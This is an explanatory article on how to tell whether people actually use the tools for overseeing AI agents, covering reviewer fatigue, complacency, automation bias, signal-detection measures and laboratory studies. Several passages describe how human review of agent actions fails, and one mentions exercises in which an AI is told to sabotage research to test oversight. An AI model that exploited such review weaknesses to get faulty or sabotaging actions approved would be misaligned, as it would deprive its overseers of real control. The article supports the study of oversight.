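# Available and exercised oversight: how to tell whether people use the tools that monitor AI systems

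## What it means to have oversight and to use it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor the system's operation and outputs, and to intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Oversight has become more pressing as AI agents have spread. These programs carry out long chains of actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Many agents come with tools for supervising them, but whether people use those tools, and how well, is harder to establish than whether the tools exist.

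Suppose a company uses an agent to clean up its customer database. The reviewer's screen shows an action log of every command the agent has run, and an automated monitor flags some entries for human attention. Before any deletion, the agent waits for the reviewer to click "approve" or "reject". The reviewer can also end the whole run with a stop button. A command to delete 1,200 rows appears in the queue with the summary "remove duplicate customer records". The reviewer has to click once to see the full command, which treats two rows as duplicates whenever surname and postcode match. It would therefore delete one record from every pair of relatives who live together and hold separate accounts.

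A company could state in its annual report that a human approves every deletion, however carefully its reviewers check them. One reviewer might open the command, notice the matching rule, test it on a copy of the table and click "reject". Another might read the summary, find it sensible and approve within four seconds. A third might keep the page open behind her email and approve the whole queue at five o'clock. All three have the same screen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) states that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight".

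### Available, exercised and effective oversight

Available oversight is the information, tools, time and authority that would let a person supervise the system. The definition includes time and authority because a reviewer who faces 600 approvals an hour has very little oversight available to her, however good the log, as does a reviewer whose manager routinely reverses her rejections.

Exercised oversight is what people do with those means: open, read, question, test, override or stop. The five o'clock reviewer had oversight available but exercised almost none of it.

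Effective oversight is exercised oversight that finds and corrects the errors it is meant to catch. Much honest work falls short of this. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on the deletion command, checks the syntax, confirms that a backup exists, and approves the command because nobody told her that the firm's customers include families with separate accounts. She exercised oversight, but the error still went through. It would also have gone through if the log had shown only the first line of the command, but then the fault would have been in the oversight available to her, and reading more closely would not have helped.

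A good outcome can happen without oversight. If the matching rule had been sound, a careless approval and a careful one would have led to the same clean table. Months without damage are therefore weak evidence that anyone is checking the system's work.

Gaube and colleagues draw a similar but slightly different distinction between the architecture of oversight, a static model of its components (task, people, technology, organisation), and its process, the flow of information through monitoring and intervention. They consider oversight effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they describe increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. In handover, the least demanding, a person takes control once the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person must spot inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. Synergy is more demanding still,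 because the person must correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, so that human and machine together do better than either would alone. A reviewer who is adequate for handover could still be unable to achieve synergy.

A closer match to the difference between having and using comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, who write about AI companies that use AI to do their own research. For them an actor has oversight to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve this: expertise, staff time, monitoring tools. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. The quantity they care about most is a difference:

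oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The subtraction does not include capacity. Chan and colleagues say that capacity does not translate directly into achievement, since cost or negligence can lead an organisation to forgo oversight it could have had. Their "capacity" is roughly the same as available oversight. Their "oversight achieved" falls between exercised and effective oversight, because only informed control counts, so clicking "approve" on a command one has not understood adds nothing to it.

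Demand is a useful addition because it can widen the gap even when reviewers work exactly as before, for example if the database agent doubles its output. Chan and colleagues list other reasons for demand to rise, including systems that make more errors than people do and decisions with higher stakes. They are also strict about what counts as evidence of achievement. The time researchers spend reviewing AI-generated work counts, but a controlled exercise in which an AI system is told to sabotage research, to see whether the company's oversight would catch it, counts as a measure of capacity.

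### What an interface can supply

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use four conditions that a person must meet to explain why some people with a good screen supervise well and others badly.

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this test, and so does a workplace that ignores the reviewer's decisions by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options".
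- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what the intervention would cause. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any course of action open to them and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this. So does a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders off.
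- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. A hiring manager who must both guard against unfairness and invite only the strongest-looking candidates has a conflict here, without any ill will.

People reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it (causal power), they know which action to take and when (epistemic access), they are in a fit state to carry it out (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions). On the paper's account, the first three conditions make up moral responsibility, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An organisation therefore cannot make someone a responsible overseer just by giving them the job title. Gaube and colleagues warn that trying to do so creates an illusion of human control, in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm but lack the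 means to prevent it.

Sterz and colleagues match sixteen factors to the conditions each one helps or hinders. Five are features of technical design: options to intervene, adaptability, understandability, interpretable inputs and outputs, and preselection of what to review. These five affect causal power or epistemic access, but none affects self-control or intentions, which depend on such things as training, motivation, rest and job design.

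A vendor can sell a stop button and a log, but these alone don't provide causal power or epistemic access. The button gives causal power only if the organisation supports the person who presses it. Epistemic access is knowledge that a person has, so a log contributes nothing to it unless someone reads it. *Don't blame me*, a 2026 paper on responsibility in human oversight, likewise advises interface designers to focus on these two conditions when the aim is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers may also have some influence over intentions. They may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely. That is a reasonable hope, though it depends more on the design of the whole job than on the interface.

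Interface details can also discourage reviewers from intervening. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can weaken oversight as well as strengthen it, since a reviewer who must file a report after every override may decide to let a doubtful output stand. A form that asks for reasons only when a reviewer rejects an output makes approval easier than rejection.

The four conditions describe a person's situation, so the results have to be counted separately. A reviewer may meet all four for a week and catch nothing because the agent makes no mistakes. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 expert seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues use the conditions to explain what effectiveness depends on, but they evaluate it by outcomes such as whether people detect and override erroneous outputs.

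### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

The difficulty of overseeing automated systems is much older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed it in chemical plants and on flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's main jobs become checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

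Watching is harder to take seriously as a problem because it looks easy. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm must therefore watch for rare faults. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen the equipment run well for a long time will not be checking it. Managers used to make operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers may tick a compulsory "I have reviewed this" box just as inattentively.

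To take over control of a plant, an operator needs skills that fade without practice and a feel for the current state of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. An operator who has only been monitoring and must act quickly has minimal information to act on, just when the plant is behaving abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

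If the company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The human monitor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task to begin with, it is unclear on what basis the monitor should accept or refuse those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

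The database agent is easier to oversee than an industrial plant in some ways and harder in others. A pending deletion can wait an hour while the reviewer reads, whereas a reactor fault needs a faster response. Chan and colleagues also note that AI systems leave extensive logs and intermediate outputs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. But much of what an agent produces is text or code with no single correct answer, whereas a plant operator could compare a temperature with its target value. Mitchell and colleagues add that plans, tool calls and reasoning arrive faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that the overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished. Better engineering has not removed the difficulty either. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a retrospective on three fields where technology plays a critical role,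 found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### Four ways that checking fails

Writers on automation use several terms for lapses in supervision, sometimes interchangeably. The mechanisms differ, and so do the remedies.

| Failure | Definition | What drives it | On the database screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | Declining response to alerts after receiving many, most of them unimportant or false | Too many alerts | After 200 pointless flags, the reviewer dismisses the flag on the deletion unread |
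| Automation complacency | Checking a system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant | Too much reliability | The agent has been right for three months, so the reviewer no longer opens the commands |
| Automation bias | Following an automated recommendation in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence | Deference to advice | The reviewer takes the word "duplicate" in the summary as settling the question |
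| Vigilance decrement | Falling detection of rare signals as a period of watching goes on | Time on watch | The reviewer would have caught the command at nine o'clock and misses it at eleven |

Mitchell and colleagues use "approval fatigue" for a problem similar to alert fatigue, in which people who face repeated permission prompts stop paying attention to what they are permitting. Complacency can develop without any prompts, because it comes from a system's good record. Part of it is sensible, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that turning to other tasks is rational when a system works well. The word "warrant" is therefore important in the definition. Automation bias, unlike complacency, requires advice to defer to, and it can affect reviewers on their first day, before the system has any record.

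Real cases mix these causes, and a single careless click could come from any of those in the table. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, and that attention is central to both. Whoever has to fix the problem still needs to tell the causes apart, because fixing one can make another worse. Cutting the number of flags relieves alert fatigue, but it also leaves reviewers watching a quieter screen, where they can lose vigilance over long shifts or become complacent because the system has a spotless record. Rotating staff every half hour addresses the vigilance decrement but doesn't help a reviewer who trusts the summary too much.

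### The signals that a record can contain

An employer or auditor can't see these states of mind directly, but they can see behaviour. An engagement signal is any recorded behaviour that they take as a sign of real review. A made-up week on the database screen shows how the usual measures work. The agent submits 400 proposals, of which 20 contain an error. The reviewer opens 300 of the proposals and rejects 34, of which 15 are faulty and 19 are sound.

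Access frequency is the proportion of times a reviewer opens monitoring information when it is available. If a reviewer opens it on 300 of 400 occasions, the access frequency is 75%. This measure only counts how often the information was opened, and the reviewer may not have read it.

Review time is the interval between opening an item and deciding on it, including any time the reviewer spends on the telephone. In discussing how to track researchers' hours, Chan and colleagues note that time spent doesn't measure mental effort, since someone may spend fewer minutes on a review while thinking harder. They also note that companies may define human review differently, so that the same term covers both a quick glance and a detailed audit.

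The override rate is the share of proposals that the reviewer rejects or changes, here 34 out of 400, or 8.5%. It includes both justified and unjustified disagreements. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who overwrite outputs to feel needed.

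Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error. Across all 400 proposals it is 5%, and it describes the agent's work rather than the reviewer's. The hit rate is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that she wrongly rejects, 19 out of 380, or 5%. These two rates come closest to measuring effectiveness, but they are the hardest figures to obtain. Software can log openings, minutes and rejections without anyone knowing which proposals were bad, but calculating a hit rate requires knowing about the errors that the reviewer missed. One solution is the planted error, a known fault or simulated anomaly that an organisation puts in front of reviewers to record whether they catch it.

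## How much checking is enough, and what an approval rate can reveal

The reviewer opened 300 of the agent's 400 proposals. The log can't show whether leaving the other 100 unread was neglect, because it doesn't show how many she should have opened. She may have skipped trivial commands to spend longer on the risky ones. Her employer needs a standard for how much checking the work warrants before calling her complacent. Researchers began to develop such a standard in the 1950s by asking how often a person should look at a dial.

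### How often an ideal observer looks

In a 1966 report for NASA, *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues started from the fact that people can't look in two places at once. Someone who monitors several instruments has to sample them in turn, and grows less certain about each one while looking at the others. The pointer may have moved, and the observer may have forgotten where it was. On this account, the observer looks again once the uncertainty passes a critical level.

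The right rate of looking depends on how fast the instrument changes. Engineers describe a fluctuating signal by its bandwidth, W, which here means the highest frequency it contains. To reconstruct the signal from evenly spaced readings, an observer has to take at least two readings per cycle of that frequency:

minimum looks per second = 2W

An observer needs to check a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 cycles per second about once a second, but one with a bandwidth of 0.03 cycles per second only every 17 seconds.

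Looking also takes time, and it takes longer when the pointer swings widely and the observer has to read it precisely. If A is the typical size of the swings and E is the reading error the observer can tolerate, the share of the observer's time that the instrument needs is

T = 2W × (K × log₂(A/E) + C)

where K is the time it takes to absorb one bit of information and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes and fixating. If the shares for all the instruments add up to more than 1, nobody can do the job, however conscientious they are. The same sum works for approvals. A reviewer who receives 600 commands an hour and needs 30 seconds to read each one has five hours of reading to do every hour.

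Senders and colleagues recognised that most real observers are "check-reading". They only want to know whether a value is within acceptable limits, and have no interest in reconstructing the signal. Looking takes effort, and a value outside the limits does harm, so the observer should look whenever the probability that the value is out of limits exceeds a threshold set by that effort and harm. Reviewing an AI agent is closer to check-reading than to reconstructing a signal.

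People follow the 2W rule only roughly. In an early experiment by Senders, five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. Their glances per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44 instead of the predicted 2. With six dials and five high-school students, the slope fell to 0.61, because the students looked too often at the slow dials and too rarely at the fast ones. In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (2018), Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and modern eye-tracking equipment, and their results closely matched those of Senders. They also found that the students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. The slope also varied with layout, from 1.00 when the dials were arranged to need the least eye movement, with the fastest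 in the middle, to 0.44 when they were arranged to need the most.

These findings make access frequency harder to use as a sign of engagement. A reviewer may open a busy agent's log fifty times a day and a quiet agent's log twice while applying the same standard to both. She will probably open a log less often if it is three menus deep. An early study of 40 pilots treated the number of glances at an instrument as a measure of its importance, but the psychologist Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots may simply have been looking at the pointers that moved fastest, as Eisma and colleagues recount.

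The sampling model has limits as a standard for AI oversight. Senders and colleagues intended it for operators working at peak load, and said that the underloaded case was harder to analyse. Many people who supervise a reliable system are underloaded. An agent's errors also often occur without warning, whereas a pointer usually drifts towards its limit before crossing it.

### What a charge of complacency has to show

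In 2000 Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used the idea of optimal sampling to argue that complacency means looking less often than the optimum. A missed signal is therefore not enough to show complacency, because even an ideal observer misses some. Senders and colleagues had explained that two instruments can need attention at the same moment, and an event on one may pass while the observer is looking at the other. The students in the Eisma experiment watched for only 90 seconds at a time, yet they pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time. Six moving dials were more than they could follow, so it would be odd to call them complacent.

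Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Accident investigators have used the term more freely. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined accidents and near misses involving track workers back to 2005 and found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, appearing in 75% of them. Aerossurance acknowledges that investigators may have used the term as a convenient label.

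In one of these cases, near Doncaster in May 2015, a team walked back from its work site along a line that was open to trains. The team had made the same walk earlier that day without trouble, and its members later agreed that complacency was a factor. They may well have been right, because one uneventful walk is poor evidence that the next will be safe. But to establish complacency by Moray and Inagaki's standard, an investigator would need to know how likely a train was and how much disruption blocking the line would have caused. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed in 2012 that investigators stop using the term and ask whether the person failed to notice the risk or noticed it and accepted it. The remedies differ, because better information helps someone who misjudged the danger but may do little for someone who understood it and went ahead.

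### A cost rule for checking

The threshold for check-reading leads to a simple rule for reviewing an AI system's work. A check is worth making when

chance of error × harm avoided × chance of catching the error > cost of checking

Suppose that reading one of the database agent's commands properly costs £5 of the reviewer's time, fixing a wrong deletion costs £1,000, and she catches 80% of the errors in the commands she reads. Reading saves an average of £800 per faulty command, so it is worthwhile if more than one command in 160 is faulty. At an error rate of 5%, she should read them all. If the agent improves until only 0.5% of its commands are faulty, the expected saving falls to £4 per command and she can reasonably skip routine ones. At that error rate, she should still read a mass deletion that could do £50,000 of damage, because the expected saving is £200. If she skips both kinds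 of command because of the agent's good record, she is being complacent only about the mass deletion.

The chance of catching the error is easy to overlook. If the screen shows only the first line of each command, the reviewer might catch 2% of errors. Even if 5% of commands were faulty, reading would then save £1 and cost £5. Not reading would be a sensible response to a bad screen, the kind of case Moray and Inagaki had in mind. Showing her the whole command would make reading worthwhile, but telling her to read the current screen would waste her time.

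The rule leaves out some of the advantages and disadvantages of checking. Wrongly rejecting a command causes delay, which should count against checking. But checking is also how an organisation learns the error rate. If nobody reads the routine commands, the figure of 0.5% goes out of date, so it makes sense to read a few even when no single reading is worth the time. The person who spends time checking may also not be the person harmed by a missed error. If a reviewer saves an hour by not reading and a customer loses an account as a result, the reviewer may be doing what is best for herself but checking far too little.

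Whether monitoring counts as complacent depends on how these costs are set. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a cost model to earlier data from a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. People working with constantly reliable automation had higher monitoring costs, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, which, according to the paper, is inconsistent with complacency as the explanation. In this model, the optimal way to sample did not depend on how reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple rule above, a lower error rate justifies less checking. An investigator's verdict on the same behaviour could therefore change with the choice of model.

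In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested a guard, a program that either lets an AI agent's action run or sends it to a person for review. He set a penalty of 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked and 1 point for sending a safe or forbidden action to the reviewer. If every action is either safe or forbidden and the reviewer never errs, the guard should send her any action with more than a 2% chance of being forbidden. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, the policy with the lowest penalty was to send almost all of them to the reviewer. Turan notes that he chose the 50-to-1 ratio himself and that a less extreme one would change this result.

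Sending everything to a person only makes sense if she can stay attentive. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, after which her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent her everything, compared with 42% when it sent her 64% of the actions. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to send her 72%, which cut the share getting through from 39% to 22%. Turan says that this pattern follows directly from the fatigue he assumed. Still, reading a harmless command can leave a reviewer with less attention for a dangerous one later in the queue, and a rule applied to one item at a time doesn't account for that.

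### Review as signal detection

After a reviewer has looked, she still has to decide whether what she sees is a fault. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, describes such decisions. Langer and co-authors applied it to human oversight of AI in 2024, and Gaube and colleagues cite that work in their account of error detection.

After reading an item, the reviewer has some degree of suspicion about it, and she rejects it if her suspicion passes a cutoff. Faulty items arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound items look odd and some faulty ones look fine. Her sensitivity is how well her suspicion separates faulty items from sound ones. Her criterion is where she places the cutoff. If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, both can be worked out from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

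sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer can't tell faulty items from sound ones, and a higher criterion means she is more inclined to approve. The reviewer in the made-up week, who caught 75% of the errors and wrongly rejected 5% of the sound proposals, has a sensitivity of 2.3 and a criterion of 0.5.

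Suppose another reviewer catches only 10% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of sound items. Her sensitivity is about 1.0. If her manager tells her to be stricter, she can lower her cutoff, but to catch half of the errors she would have to reject about 15% of sound items. To catch more errors without rejecting more sound items, she needs higher sensitivity, which might come from training, more time or a screen that shows the full command. Gaube and colleagues say that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. The first two affect sensitivity. Whether an intervention works is a separate question of causal power.

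The best cutoff for rejecting an item depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common errors are. Suppose missing an error is 50 times as bad as wrongly rejecting a sound item. If 2% of items are faulty, the reviewer should reject an item as soon as it looks more like a faulty one than a sound one. If 0.2% are faulty, she should reject it only when the evidence favours a fault by about ten to one. A careful reviewer will therefore approve more doubtful items as errors become rarer, even without any tendency to overlook rare errors.

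All these rates assume that somebody can say which items are errors. That is easy when a command deletes the wrong customer, but harder when an agent installs an unfamiliar software package without asking. Turan had a language model label his 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. The figure is only suggestive because the model stood in for people, but one reviewer could count a rejection as a hit and another could count it as a false alarm.

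### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

An organisation that only counts approvals and rejections has an override rate, which mixes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in proportions set by prevalence:

override rate = prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

If every item the reviewer doesn't override counts as approved, the approval rate is 100% minus the override rate. As an example, two reviewers might each handle 1,000 items and wrongly reject 1% of the sound ones. The careless reviewer catches 10% of the 20 errors their system makes. The careful reviewer has a better system, which makes only 2 errors, and catches 80% of them. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

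| | Careless reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 items | 20 | 2 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Sound items rejected | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Total overrides | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Approval rate | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Errors approved | 18.0 | 0.4 |

The log would show about 12 rejections for each reviewer, although the careless one let through 45 times as many errors. Someone who read nothing and rejected every 85th item would produce the same total. Auditing the rejections would not help much either, because the reviewers differ almost entirely in the items they approved. About 17% of the careless reviewer's rejections are justified, compared with 14% of the careful reviewer's.

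Re-reviewing a sample of approvals is therefore more informative. If an auditor rereads 200 of each reviewer's approvals, she can expect to find three or four errors by the careless reviewer and will usually find none by the careful one. In Gaube and colleagues' example of AI-assisted brain scans, a senior radiologist similarly audits diagnostic decisions. An audit will miss errors that the auditor doesn't recognize, however. If she also doesn't know that relatives can hold separate accounts, she will approve the same faulty deletions and the sample will appear free of errors.

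It also helps to know the system's error rate, for example from an independent test on similar work. A reviewer who rejects fewer items than there are errors must be missing some. If the organisation knows that about 20 of the 1,000 items were faulty, 11.8 overrides can catch at most 59% of the errors, even if every rejection was justified. To find the actual hit rate, the organisation has to check which rejections were justified. Assuming a false-alarm rate instead is risky, because a small change in it can greatly change the result. With an assumed rate of 1%, the formula gives the careless reviewer's true hit rate of 10%, but with 0.5% it gives about 35%.

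Planting errors in the work makes it possible to measure a reviewer's hit rate without knowing how many real errors there are. Out of 50 planted errors, the careless reviewer would catch about 5 and the careful reviewer about 40. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones and that the reviewers don't recognise them as tests. There also have to be enough planted errors to rule out luck.

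Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose 5% of a system's outputs are faulty, and its reviewer catches 80% of the faults and wrongly rejects 1% of the sound outputs. Her override rate is about 5%, and 10 errors get through in every 1,000 items. A year later the rate has fallen to 1.8%. The developers may have cut the share of faulty outputs to 1%, in which case she now lets through 2 errors per 1,000 items. Or the system may be no better and she now catches only 17% of the faults, letting through more than 41 errors per 1,000. She may also have learned which odd-looking outputs are harmless and stopped rejecting them, which lowers the override rate without making the system less safe. Several of these changes can happen together, since a reviewer has reason to check a system less as it improves.

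## Laboratory experiments on people who supervise automation

Laboratory researchers choose when the automation fails, so they know which outputs were faulty, unlike an employer who has only an override rate. They can hold the error rate steady, count every error that people miss and record what each person looked at first.

### Monitoring as one job among several

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presents its experiments on forty people as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Over four 30-minute sessions, participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions,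 either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. They were therefore able to do the monitoring, and the trouble appeared when tracking and fuel competed for their attention. (The sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display.)

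The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found across the studies it analysed that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices were complacent, and simple practice didn't eliminate the problem. Automation bias also affected both groups, in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer won't necessarily prevent it. A company that asks its engineers to approve an agent's commands on top of their own work creates the conditions in which complacency appeared in these studies.

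Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from missed failures, but by Moray and Inagaki's standard of optimal sampling, missed failures are not enough to show complacency. To apply that standard, researchers have to count how often people look and know how often they need to look.

### Checks made against checks needed

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology did this with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and other values in range until a part fails. A red light then comes on and an automated aid names the fault, such as a leaking valve. The participant can compare this diagnosis with the raw data, but the tank levels, flow rates and graphs are hidden. Each one appears for ten seconds after a mouse click, so the software has a record of every reading a person opens. Each fault also has known symptoms, so the researchers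 know which readings a person needs to confirm the diagnosis, usually between two and four. They could then calculate

verification score = needed readings opened ÷ readings needed

Someone who opens three of the four readings that a diagnosis requires scores 75%.

The Berlin group first used this measure in a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, some of whom experienced rare failures of the aid during training. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and that they had generally checked less than the rest. Those who had experienced failures in training checked more, though still not perfectly.

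Experiencing failures may help people only against the kind of failure they have met. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, another study with 24 participants, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some trainees experience faults for which the aid gave no alarm and only told others that failures could happen. Trainees who had experienced the missing alarms relied less on the alarm and overlooked fewer faults, but they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and followed wrong ones just as readily. By analogy, a reviewer who learns that an agent's monitor can miss a dangerous command may still believe the agent's summary of what a command does.

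Manzey and colleagues then tested 56 engineering students after a 4.5-hour training session. Fourteen diagnosed every fault themselves, and 42 had one of three versions of an automated aid. The simplest version only named the fault, and the most automated one also carried out the repair once the participant confirmed it. The researchers warned everyone that the aid was imperfect and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid made 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

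People with the aid identified almost 100% of the faults that it diagnosed correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. But 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 unaided participants identified that fault correctly. On these figures, if people kept following bad advice at the same rate, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before they did as well without it. It may therefore make sense to use such an aid even if the people using it are poor at catching its errors.

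While the aid was right, participants opened 93.5% of the needed readings, and this figure held steady over two hours. They did cut back on readings that were useful but not necessary. An auditor who counted clicks could have mistaken this decline for complacency, although participants had mainly dropped redundant checks. They did 97.6% of the needed checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest, which required them to operate the system as well as read it. People with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip these extra steps.

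### Looking without noticing

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. They may have seen the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, or they may have opened the readings out of habit without taking in the numbers, like the operators Bainbridge described.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tried to distinguish between these explanations. They trained 88 engineering students on the same simulation and gave each an aid that eventually made a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected that diagnosis, the program stopped and the researchers asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had opened and what those readings had shown.

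Eleven people accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had skipped at least one needed reading. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower, and the fourth could not recall how two readings compared although, according to the log, he had opened both. The fifth described the contradictory evidence correctly but could not give a clear reason for following the aid anyway. Among the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar memory gaps.

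A memory test can't fully establish what people noticed. Someone may have noticed the low flow and then misremembered it because they had just agreed with a diagnosis that implied normal flow. But the researchers asked immediately, and ordinary forgetting can't easily explain the difference between four people out of five and four out of 77.

Across the two experiments, 29 people followed wrong advice, and 16 of them had opened all the decisive information. All 16 would get a perfect score for access if they were scored from a log. To find out whether a reviewer at the database company understood a command she opened, someone would have to ask her what it does.

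Reichenbach and colleagues also varied the participants' experience of the aid. Half of them met an earlier wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Before the final one, the aid was right either 5 or 20 times in a row. The number of people who followed the final wrong diagnosis was:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
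| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the 44 people who had not experienced an earlier failure, 9 followed the bad advice, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Nearly all of that difference comes from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were 3 and 2, too close to show that an earlier failure protected people. A longer record of good advice didn't make people more likely to accept the error, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

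In the longer sessions, people who had seen the aid fail early on opened 97.4% of the needed readings, while the others opened 92.0%, and the gap lasted the full two hours. Their trust in the aid recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. They did not take measurably longer to decide, so an employer who recorded only review time would have missed the difference.

The 2010 review concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results support the conclusion about instructions, since people followed wrong advice after explicit warnings to check it. Training that included real failures did help in those experiments, reducing errors without eliminating them.

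### Reviewing a coding agent's work

The students in Berlin had learned which readings to open for each fault. People who review an AI agent's code usually have no such list and must work out for themselves what could be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people doing this. Most rated themselves intermediate Python programmers, while six rated themselves beginners and seven advanced. Each completed six short tasks in which an AI coding agent wrote a function. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent, and the code had to pass automated checks before they handed it over.

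In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a silent defect that the automated checks did not catch. In the last two, the defect was visible because the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Each of the two rounds had one task of each kind, and after the first round participants saw the results for their three solutions.

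One task was to calculate what each member of a club owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The silent defect made the code ignore refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the member should owe nothing but the code would report the full charge.

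Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is a person's own view of how carefully and successfully they checked the code, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what the person visibly did to evaluate the code, and it corresponds closely to exercised oversight. Effective oversight means that the person found the defect and fixed it.

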